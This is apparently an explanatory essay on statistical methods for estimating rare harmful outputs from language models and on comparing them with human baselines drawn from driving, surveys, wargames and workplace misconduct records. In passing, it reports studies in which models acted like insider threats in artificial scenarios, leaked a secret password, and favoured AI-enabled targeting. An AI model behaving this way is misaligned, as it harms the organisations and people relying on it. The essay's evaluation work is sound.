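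They also tested the method of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples in each of five runs. The average estimates were off by 31% for disinformation requests, 44% for harassment and 129% for illegal goods. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, which is common enough to count, and simple counting with the same number of samples would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. For disinformation and harassment, the altered copy was harmful less often than the original, although it is meant to be harmful more often.

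The most convincing estimates for very rare events are for harmless ones. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that a given token appears somewhere in a short passage, down to about one in a billion. They could check these estimates because a model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and adding up the given token's probabilities along ordinary passages gives an accurate answer even if the token never appears. With 128 samples from an altered GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. That is a wide margin, but direct counting with 128 samples would nearly always give zero. Nobody has an equally good check for harmful behaviour, which can take too many forms to add up token by token.

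Evaluators can also explore rare responses without a separate altered copy. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes a response a little at a time, using a score of the response to shift sampling towards unusual ones. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it never reached them, probably because small changes rarely lead from ordinary text to an isolated group of unusual responses.

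### Subset simulation

Subset simulation writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For a severity score and a threshold τ, the evaluator picks a rising series of milder thresholds b₁, b₂ and so on:

P(severity ≥ τ) = P(≥ b₁) × P(≥ b₂, given ≥ b₁) × … × P(≥ τ, given ≥ the last b)

The procedure for prompts is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a chosen distribution, and grade the model's response to each.
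2. Set b₁ at the grade that the worst 100 responses reach.
3. Use those 100 prompts as seeds. Make small random changes to them, and keep a changed prompt only if its response still reaches b₁. An acceptance rule also keeps the prompts in their original proportions. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with b₂ and so on, until at least a tenth of the responses reach τ.

Suppose the worst tenth of the first set of responses reach grade 40, the worst tenth of the second set reach 60, and the worst tenth of the third reach 75. In the fourth and final set, 250 of the 1,000 responses reach 90. The estimated probability of a response reaching grade 90 is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.00025. Since each new set reuses 100 prompts, the procedure takes 3,700 responses. Sampling 3,700 responses directly would produce about one that reaches grade 90.

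The advantage of subset simulation over direct counting grows as the event gets rarer. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the number of responses needed rises with the logarithm of 1/P for subset simulation and with 1/P itself for direct counting. With steps of one tenth, a one-in-a-billion event takes nine sets and about 8,200 responses. However, each step has a standard error of at least 9.5%, and these errors accumulate to at least 28% over nine steps. The total is higher in practice because prompts from the same seed resemble each other. Evaluators can use steps larger than one tenth, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3.

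Eshra and colleagues built RareTrap, a tool that applies subset simulation to language models. It needs only the model's responses, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Subset simulation needs a distribution of prompts that can change in small steps, which text doesn't naturally provide. RareTrap therefore draws 200 random numbers and uses a small "surrogate" model's representations of words to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. Changing the numbers slightly produces a nearby prompt.

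The researchers measured two wasteful behaviours: extremely long responses and endless repetition. With prompts based on Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, the probability of a response of at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models. It was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. The Claude estimate took 3,700 responses.

These probabilities depend heavily on the artificial prompts. For one Nvidia model, Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own word representations and 0.9% when they came from Qwen's. This is why the researchers describe the figures as controlled reference measures and not as rates in deployment. A developer could use them to compare two models on the same prompts, but couldn't conclude from them that 1.3% of GPT-5.4's users get a 20,000-token response.

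In four comparisons with direct counting, RareTrap's average estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons covered. Many of the events were not rare. For 16 of the 40 results for open models, the first 200 prompts were enough and subset simulation wasn't needed.

Tied scores can distort the estimate. If 15% of responses are graded at or above the threshold, but the calculation counts that step as 10%, the final estimate will be a third too low. The current version of RareTrap doesn't correct for this.

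The method has a more serious problem when no responses score between ordinary and catastrophic. In the running example, ordinary grades spread evenly from 0 to 50 and harmful responses score 90. If one in a million responses were harmful, the thresholds would rise from 45 to 49.5 to 49.95, and the method would keep searching among prompts that produce slightly worse ordinary responses. It would find the harmful prompts only if they happened to be close to these prompts. A score that records only whether a response is harmful is even worse, because it has no intermediate grades.

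*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses a similar problem in earlier methods that search for triggering inputs. For the rarest events, these methods often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero. The paper instead runs the series of thresholds on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), where small changes are easier to make. This avoids many of the zeros, but it samples from a fitted approximation of the real activations, so the estimates are only as good as that approximation.

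Tests of the new method used very small models and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally. When underestimates mattered much more, an older method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. A developer deciding whether to release a model might prefer the older method for that reason, but an estimate that is always too high is hard to compare fairly with a human rate.

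Splitting also works within a single response. Liu and colleagues pause generation at intervals, copy the partial responses that look most likely to end badly, and drop some of the others. Suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two look risky. The evaluator could continue with 25 copies of each risky response, which share the pair's total weight of 0.02, and 50 of the ordinary responses, which share 0.98. If five of the risky copies and none of the ordinary responses end in harm, the estimate is 5 × 0.02/50 = 0.002.

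All the text comes from the original model, so the samples remain valid if the definition of harm changes. But for toxic stories with a probability of about one in 80,000, even the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct counting, and estimates from single runs still varied by more than the probability itself.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the study of the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to predict how bad the worst query will be among a large number that a model has not yet received.

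They begin with each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. Their "Gumbel-tail" method then works as follows:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line to them, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
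4. Set S = 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n should exceed:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many queries has multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. A straight line in ψ means that this factor stays the same, so one query in 10,000 should reach 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. A developer could therefore learn from 1,000 apparently safe queries that a much larger deployment would probably include a fairly dangerous one.

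Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using four Anthropic models, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when a sample of 900 queries was used to forecast the worst of 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

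The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50). If 72% of them were within one order, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways to give the same information. In a smaller test that sampled complete responses, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

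The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the line stays straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing types

Noise comes from which queries happen to be in the test. Curvature is the error from a tail that bends away from the line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. Missing types are rare kinds of query that the test set lacks, and they always make the forecast too low. In the example, suppose one query in 10,000 is of an unusual type that succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%, even though about ten of them would be of this dangerous type.

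This also happens with real users' prompts. For toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

One approach is to train the model so that its failures become easier to predict. During training, the researchers repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test set and a larger simulated deployment, forecast the worst scores in the deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for a small program that moves through a grid while avoiding traps.

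Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one version of the password game without a safeguard, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any training signal that would directly raise a task's risk score. With this safeguard, the worst risk in the password game fell enormously. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler form of training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The tests covered only the kinds of task the models had trained on, so the forecast could still fail on a new type of query.

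### Three methods for three questions

The methods aren't interchangeable, because each holds something different fixed.

| Method | What stays fixed | What varies | What the evaluator needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | One prompt | The response | Token probabilities and an altered copy | Missed kinds of harm and unstable weights |
| Subset simulation of prompts | The prompt distribution and the severity score | The prompt | Responses with graded severity | No mild failures leading to the severe ones |
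| Extreme value forecasting | The prompt distribution and the risk score | The number of queries | A risk score for every test query | A tail that changes shape beyond the data |

The rate for one prompt doesn't reliably predict the rate for other prompts, even very similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. The rewording could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that produced harm at least once in 100 tries was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the worst rewording.

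An evaluator comparing a model with people usually needs the average rate over many prompts. Importance sampling can estimate the rate for each prompt, but a few dangerous prompts may account for most of the average. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to harm half the time and the rest never do, the overall rate is one in 20,000. An evaluator who measured the rate perfectly for each of 500 random prompts would still have a 95% chance of finding an average of zero.

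Combining the methods helps somewhat. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose harm rate is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 0.1% of prompts exceed a rate of 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates in this formula and predicted the worst rates among unseen prompts fairly well. But they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could be in both the test set and the "unseen" set. Predictions for entirely new requests would probably be worse.

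Safety can also affect the choice of method. Importance sampling and subset simulation deliberately produce many failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that this could be dangerous if the failures are severe. The risk is small for text that nobody uses, but larger for an agent with access to real systems. Extrapolation has the advantage that the evaluator doesn't need to cause the severe failure first.

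### The human half of the comparison

These methods do little to help measure how often people do harm. Importance sampling requires the exact probability of each response, which researchers can't look up for a person. They also can't make an altered copy of a person whose response probabilities differ from the original's by a known ratio. They can recruit groups who are more likely to cause harm and adjust for how common those groups are, but they still have to observe enough harmful acts in each group to estimate its rate.

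Subset simulation would be no easier with people. A researcher would have to give them thousands of questions, each chosen because an earlier answer was bad, and push them towards worse and worse behaviour. Unlike a model, which can start each conversation with no memory of the last, people remember previous questions, get tired and notice what the researcher is looking for, so their later answers wouldn't come from the same distribution as their first ones.

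Extreme value theory is the exception, because a researcher can fit a tail to human severity grades without repeating or altering anything. But Jones and colleagues' version uses the probability that each query leads to harm, and estimating that for a person would take many independent answers to the same question. A researcher who fitted the observed grades instead would be extrapolating from perhaps ten answers out of 1,000, with no large human sample to check the result. Resampling a language model in place of people isn't safe either, because models often leave out rare human behaviour, as Wu and Shi found with malice.

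Better methods therefore reduce only the model's share of the uncertainty. For independent samples,

variance of the difference = variance of the model's rate + variance of the human rate

Suppose an evaluator samples 1,000 responses from people and 1,000 from the model, and one response in each sample causes harm. Each estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the evaluator then learned the model's rate exactly, the standard error of the difference would fall only to about 0.1 points.

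Even when the model's rate is very low and precisely known, comparing it with the human rate can remain almost uninformative. With one harmful response among 1,000 human ones, the 95% confidence interval for the human rate runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. A model with a known rate of 0.01% could therefore produce harmful responses anywhere from four times as often as people to 1/56 as often, and only more human data would narrow that range.

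## Where can human data on rare events come from?

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times in a day, but researchers usually compare its answers with only a few dozen or a few hundred human ones. Driverless cars are the main exception, because governments have recorded human crashes and mileage for decades. A good human benchmark requires records like these, which language models are far from having.

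### What a small human sample can rule out

Even with unlimited model responses, a KS test on m human responses can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about 1.36/√m. If the event never appears among those m responses, its human rate could still be as high as about 3/m, by the rule of three.

| Human responses | Smallest gap KS can reliably detect | Highest human rate if the event never appears |
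|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.26 | 10.1% |
| 48 | 0.20 | 6.1% |
| 63 | 0.17 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.03% |

Even if none of 200 people gives a harmful answer, the true human rate could be above 1%, so a model that gives one 1% of the time could still be safer than people. Most human baselines are smaller than 200. Kamath and colleagues, for example, had a median of 28 human ratings per item. Larger surveys soon have the same problem when they are split into groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) warn in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that finer demographic categories leave fewer respondents and unstable reference distributions.

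Researchers often choose a sample size that suits averages. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI agents playing a character stay consistent, recruited people in five waves and stopped at 63, when the baseline statistics had stabilized. That is a sensible rule for estimating a mean, but a sample of 63 provides very little information about rare behavior. If 1% of people do something, there is a 53% chance that nobody in the sample does it.

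Many published baselines are also hard to judge because the papers leave out how the researchers collected them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why.

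The choice of people also matters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. Such a sample suits a test of general ability. For a question like "how often does someone with access to the payroll system steal from it?", the relevant people are payroll staff, and a representative sample of adults would contain almost none.

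### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes their crashes and mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, all of them Waymo employees, describe how to build a human crash rate to set beside those figures. With a later adjustment for location, the method goes roughly like this:

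1. Take police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.
3. Count crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.78 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by total mileage makes human drivers look much safer than they are.
4. For injury crashes, add an estimate of the 32% that nobody reports to the police.
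5. Give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, a step that *Dynamic Benchmarks* introduced.

Each step can change the answer a lot. After the correction for under-reporting, San Francisco had 5.82 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in 2022, compared with 1.76 nationally. If the evaluator used the national figure, a fleet that drove as well as San Francisco drivers would look more than three times as dangerous as human drivers.

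The correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate of injury crashes by nearly half, and it comes from national estimates that may not fit each city.

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The company reports the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which together let us calculate the numbers of expected and observed crashes. A 94.82% reduction, equal to 55 fewer crashes, implies about 58 expected at the human rate (55/0.9482) and 3 observed.

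| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Observed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three crashes against a benchmark of 58 is very strong evidence of a difference. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

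The serious-injury benchmark has no such correction, though it probably needs one. Scanlon and colleagues cite a comparison of hospital and police records in San Francisco in which 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of severely injured pedestrians had no police report. These missing reports make human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo, for its part, counts one of its own crashes as serious only after a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown until then. Two more confirmed cases would raise the count from three to five and lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

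The city figures need more care. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which appears as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

### What the figures can and can't say about deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. They applied the rule of three to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that distance, which seemed absurd for a test fleet at the time of the calculation.

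But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately. It says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference. The "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so none, some or all of the three crashes could be fatal.

Scanlon and colleagues give 2022 rates for human drivers of 24 vehicles in fatal crashes per billion miles in the Phoenix area, 40 in San Francisco and 23 in Los Angeles, against 18 nationally. If humans had driven the taxis' miles, those city rates, with the national rate for Austin and Atlanta, would imply about eight vehicles in fatal crashes. Using the national rate everywhere gives about five. Neither estimate accounts for where in each city the taxis drive.

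The conclusion about deaths depends on how many of the three crashes were fatal. If none were, that would be good evidence of a lower rate, because even with five fatal crashes expected, there would be none less than 1% of the time. If all three were, the evidence would be weak, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes between 6% and 28% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

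Scanlon and colleagues also calculated the mileage needed for 80% power, using the national rate. A fleet would need 340 million miles if its fatal-crash rate were a tenth of the human rate, 1.45 billion if it were half, and 7.5 billion if it were 25% higher. A fleet slightly deadlier than people could therefore drive for years before anyone could detect the difference from deaths alone.

### A separate estimate, and a different mix of crashes

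The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To correct for unreported human crashes, the researchers removed the driverless crashes that nobody would have reported if a person had been driving, rather than adding the missing human crashes.

Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 736 incidents, 22% met that standard, including doubtful cases. An evaluator who skipped this step would have counted more than four times as many crashes.

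Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Police in California don't have to report crashes without injuries to the state, so human drivers there may look safer than they are. This might explain part of the San Francisco figure, but not all of it, because Los Angeles has the same rules and showed a 71% reduction.

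A total can also hide a change in the types of crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined what share of crashes belongs to each type. Calculating these shares doesn't require mileage, so the comparison can include companies that keep theirs secret. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' accounts of their crashes into the categories of a national sample of human crashes.

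The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

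By Waymo's own counts, front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

Jang also found that a sensible measure of severity can mean different things for the two groups. Companies often tow a driverless car because it can't restart its automation, even when it has little damage. Driverless cars are also empty in about half of their crashes, so there are fewer people to hurt, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash caused an injury. An empty car doesn't reduce the risk to people in the street, so whether to adjust for occupancy depends on whose risk the evaluator wants to measure.

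### Which drivers, and on which roads?

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so it is easier to beat than the performance of a sober, attentive driver. A passenger choosing between a self-driving car and a careful friend might reasonably want the harder comparison. Waymo took a similar view in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), where it aimed for a benchmark based on a "nominal safe driver".

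Police record whether a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so a crash rate per mile can't be calculated for those drivers alone. For comparison with humans, Waymo uses a model of an attentive driver in its simulations and the whole driving population for its crash rates.

Insurance claims allow some narrower comparisons. Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers. Against drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The choice of benchmark made little difference to these figures, but Jang (2026) notes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that the injury figure rests on only two claims. The paper also notes that every software release changes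 the risk. Pooling several years of driving gives a larger sample, but part of it describes software that is no longer in use.

Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, lists other objections: the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, catastrophic crashes are few, and much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The IIHS study partly answers the last objection, though it too relies on Waymo's mileage figures.

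The roads seriously limit what the results cover. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found that fatal-crash rates differed by a factor of 7.5 between Memphis and Boston, and were 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than during the day on weekdays. Waymo's published comparison can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison is therefore unfair to Waymo if its taxis do more late-night driving than people do, and too generous if they do less. The results also don't cover driving in snow.

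Driving data still allow a far better comparison than anyone can make for a language model. The IIHS study compared 222 billion miles of human driving with 50 million miles from Waymo. Waymo shows that once there are more than about 100 million human miles, adding more hardly narrows the interval. The scarce data in driving are the automated miles, which grow every week, whereas for language models the human sample is too small and each new response costs money.

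### Careless, joking and machine-written answers

A survey can reach more people than an experiment, but its rarest answers are the least trustworthy. Suppose 0.1% of people sincerely hold some extreme view, and 2% of respondents click at random among five options. The random clickers add 0.4 percentage points, so the survey finds about 0.5%, five times the true rate. People who choose the most outrageous option as a joke inflate its rate more than the same number of random clickers, because all of their answers go to that option. Compared with this survey, a model that gave the extreme answer 0.3% of the time would look safer than people, even though its rate is three times the true human rate.

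Some respondents now paste in answers from a chatbot. If a fifth of the "human" answers come from a chatbot that never produces malicious ones, the measured rate of malice falls by a fifth. If the chatbot also resembles the model under test, the evaluator is partly comparing the model with itself.

Researchers remove bad answers, which is usually right when estimating an average but dangerous when estimating a tail. Kamath and colleagues put five attention checks among the questions and excluded everyone who failed more than one. This is less risky than deleting answers because they are extreme, since the checks provide evidence separate from the answers themselves.

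*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* removed outliers from the answers of its 500 human participants and its 26 models. It used a common rule that finds the range containing the middle half of the answers and deletes any answer more than 1.5 times that range's width above or below it. This is a defensible choice for estimating a typical judgement.

In the running example, the rule would delete every model grade above about 76, including the grades of all ten harmful responses, before the comparison began.

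The study's models sometimes behaved a bit like that example. On several questions, nearly all of their answers were identical, with "occasional aberrant outputs" far from the rest. Some of these survived the trimming, and the researchers say such outliers don't materially affect their tests, including KS. That is a problem for a safety evaluator, who needs tests that detect rare outputs.

### Putting experts through the same crisis

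Sometimes an event is so rare that no useful record exists. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) cites the scarcity of real data on decisions close to war as its reason for using a wargame. A wargame lets a researcher create the rare situation and give people and models the same briefing.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts, who advised a US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. The players chose from 21 possible actions over two rounds. Before the second round, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all old models now, simulate teams of players in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

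GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that weren't significantly different from the experts'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This is limited evidence of similarity because the experts played in teams, which left only 48 human games. For an action that half the teams chose, a difference of up to about 18 percentage points could be statistically insignificant.

The differences went in both directions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more inclined than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but all three models had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulates nuclear crises with newer models, summarises the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive than human participants", but the original result is less clear-cut. Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing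 the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models probably missed much of the variety that real teams would show.

The small number of teams matters most for drastic actions. If none of 48 teams ordered an extreme strike, up to 6% of such teams might still do so. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 teams, none of which ordered the strike, or over 13,000 experts at the same team size. There may not be that many willing national security experts. The players also know that nobody will die, so even a perfect estimate would describe only how experts behave in games.

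Medical cases are easier to repeat, but the number of participants is still small. If none of the 101 physicians in the NOHARM study had made a particular dangerous mistake, as many as 3% of doctors might still make it.

### Records of fraud, medical error and insider misuse

Employers, hospitals and courts hold records of misconduct at work, which seem like the natural reference for an AI agent that does office work. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* compares harmful behaviour by models to an insider threat, in which a trusted employee turns against the company. Its scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic said it knew of no such cases in real use at the time. All the models the study covered are now old. *From 8B to Frontier* extended an earlier study of such scenarios to 22 models, and found that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved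 0% to 1% of the time in every condition.

Company records can't directly show whether a rate of 1% is better or worse than an employee's, because companies know only how many staff they caught, not how many faced a tempting situation like the ones in the test.

Suppose a firm's employees complete 20 million tasks in a year, and the firm catches five of them stealing data. An AI agent does another 20 million tasks and steals data ten times. On paper the agent is twice as bad. But the firm logs everything the agent does, and might catch only a quarter of human thieves. The correction is

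true ratio = recorded ratio × (share of human cases caught)/(share of model cases caught)

which gives 2 × 0.25/1 = 0.5, so the agent is really half as bad. The verdict depends entirely on the share of thefts that nobody discovered, which is about the hardest number in the whole calculation to find. If hospital and police records can disagree about a third of severe injuries, records of something people deliberately hide will surely be worse.

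The unit of exposure can also change the result. If the agent's tasks are ten times shorter than a person's, it does far less work in those 20 million tasks, and its rate relative to people's is ten times higher when measured per hour instead of per task. Miles are the accepted unit for driving, but office work has no equally natural unit, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing which makes the model look good.

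Medical records have a different mismatch. A hospital usually records an error after it has reached a patient or after a colleague has noticed and chosen to report it. An evaluator grading a model's advice counts every dangerous recommendation, including those a nurse or pharmacist would have stopped. This is the scraped-underside problem again, and the IIHS method could help. For each model failure, the evaluator would judge whether anyone would have recorded the same error by a member of staff. These judgements would be subjective, as they were in the IIHS study, which required two of its three researchers to agree.

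### Should the human rate be the standard at all?

For some harms, the human rate may be the wrong target even if someone could measure it. Crashes involving human drivers killed 42,514 people in the United States in 2022, and few would call that number acceptable just because people caused it. The law doesn't automatically accept common behaviour as good enough either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* describes an earlier survey in which people's idea of a reasonable amount fell between the amounts they thought were average and ideal.

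The argument is stronger when a model gives far more answers than people do. Suppose people give some kind of advice a million times a year and cause serious harm in 0.1% of cases, or 1,000 times. A model causes harm in 0.02% of cases but gives the advice 20 million times. Its rate of harm is one-fifth of the human rate, but it causes harm 4,000 times, four times as often as people do. For a harm such as helping to build a weapon that could kill thousands, the rate per answer seems irrelevant, and a fixed limit on the total risk makes more sense.

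In practice the public sometimes applies an absolute standard to cars too, regardless of their average crash rate. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down whole driverless programmes. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Refusing to use a machine can leave people exposed to the harm it was meant to reduce. If a driverless taxi stays in the garage, a person drives the passenger instead, with a human driver's risk of crashing. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. An absolute limit that ignores the alternative can therefore lead to more deaths.

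This is a strong reply when the machine replaces a person. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before it caused more of those crashes in total. The reply is much weaker when the machine makes possible something that hardly anyone could do before, because people were causing little harm that it could prevent.

An absolute limit is also practical because the evaluator no longer needs a human sample. All the effort can go into measuring the model, where importance sampling and the other methods for very small probabilities can help. But confirming a limit of one harmful response in a billion by counting would still take three billion clean responses. Someone also has to choose the limit, and if a regulator sets it at, say, a tenth of the human rate, the evaluator needs human data again.
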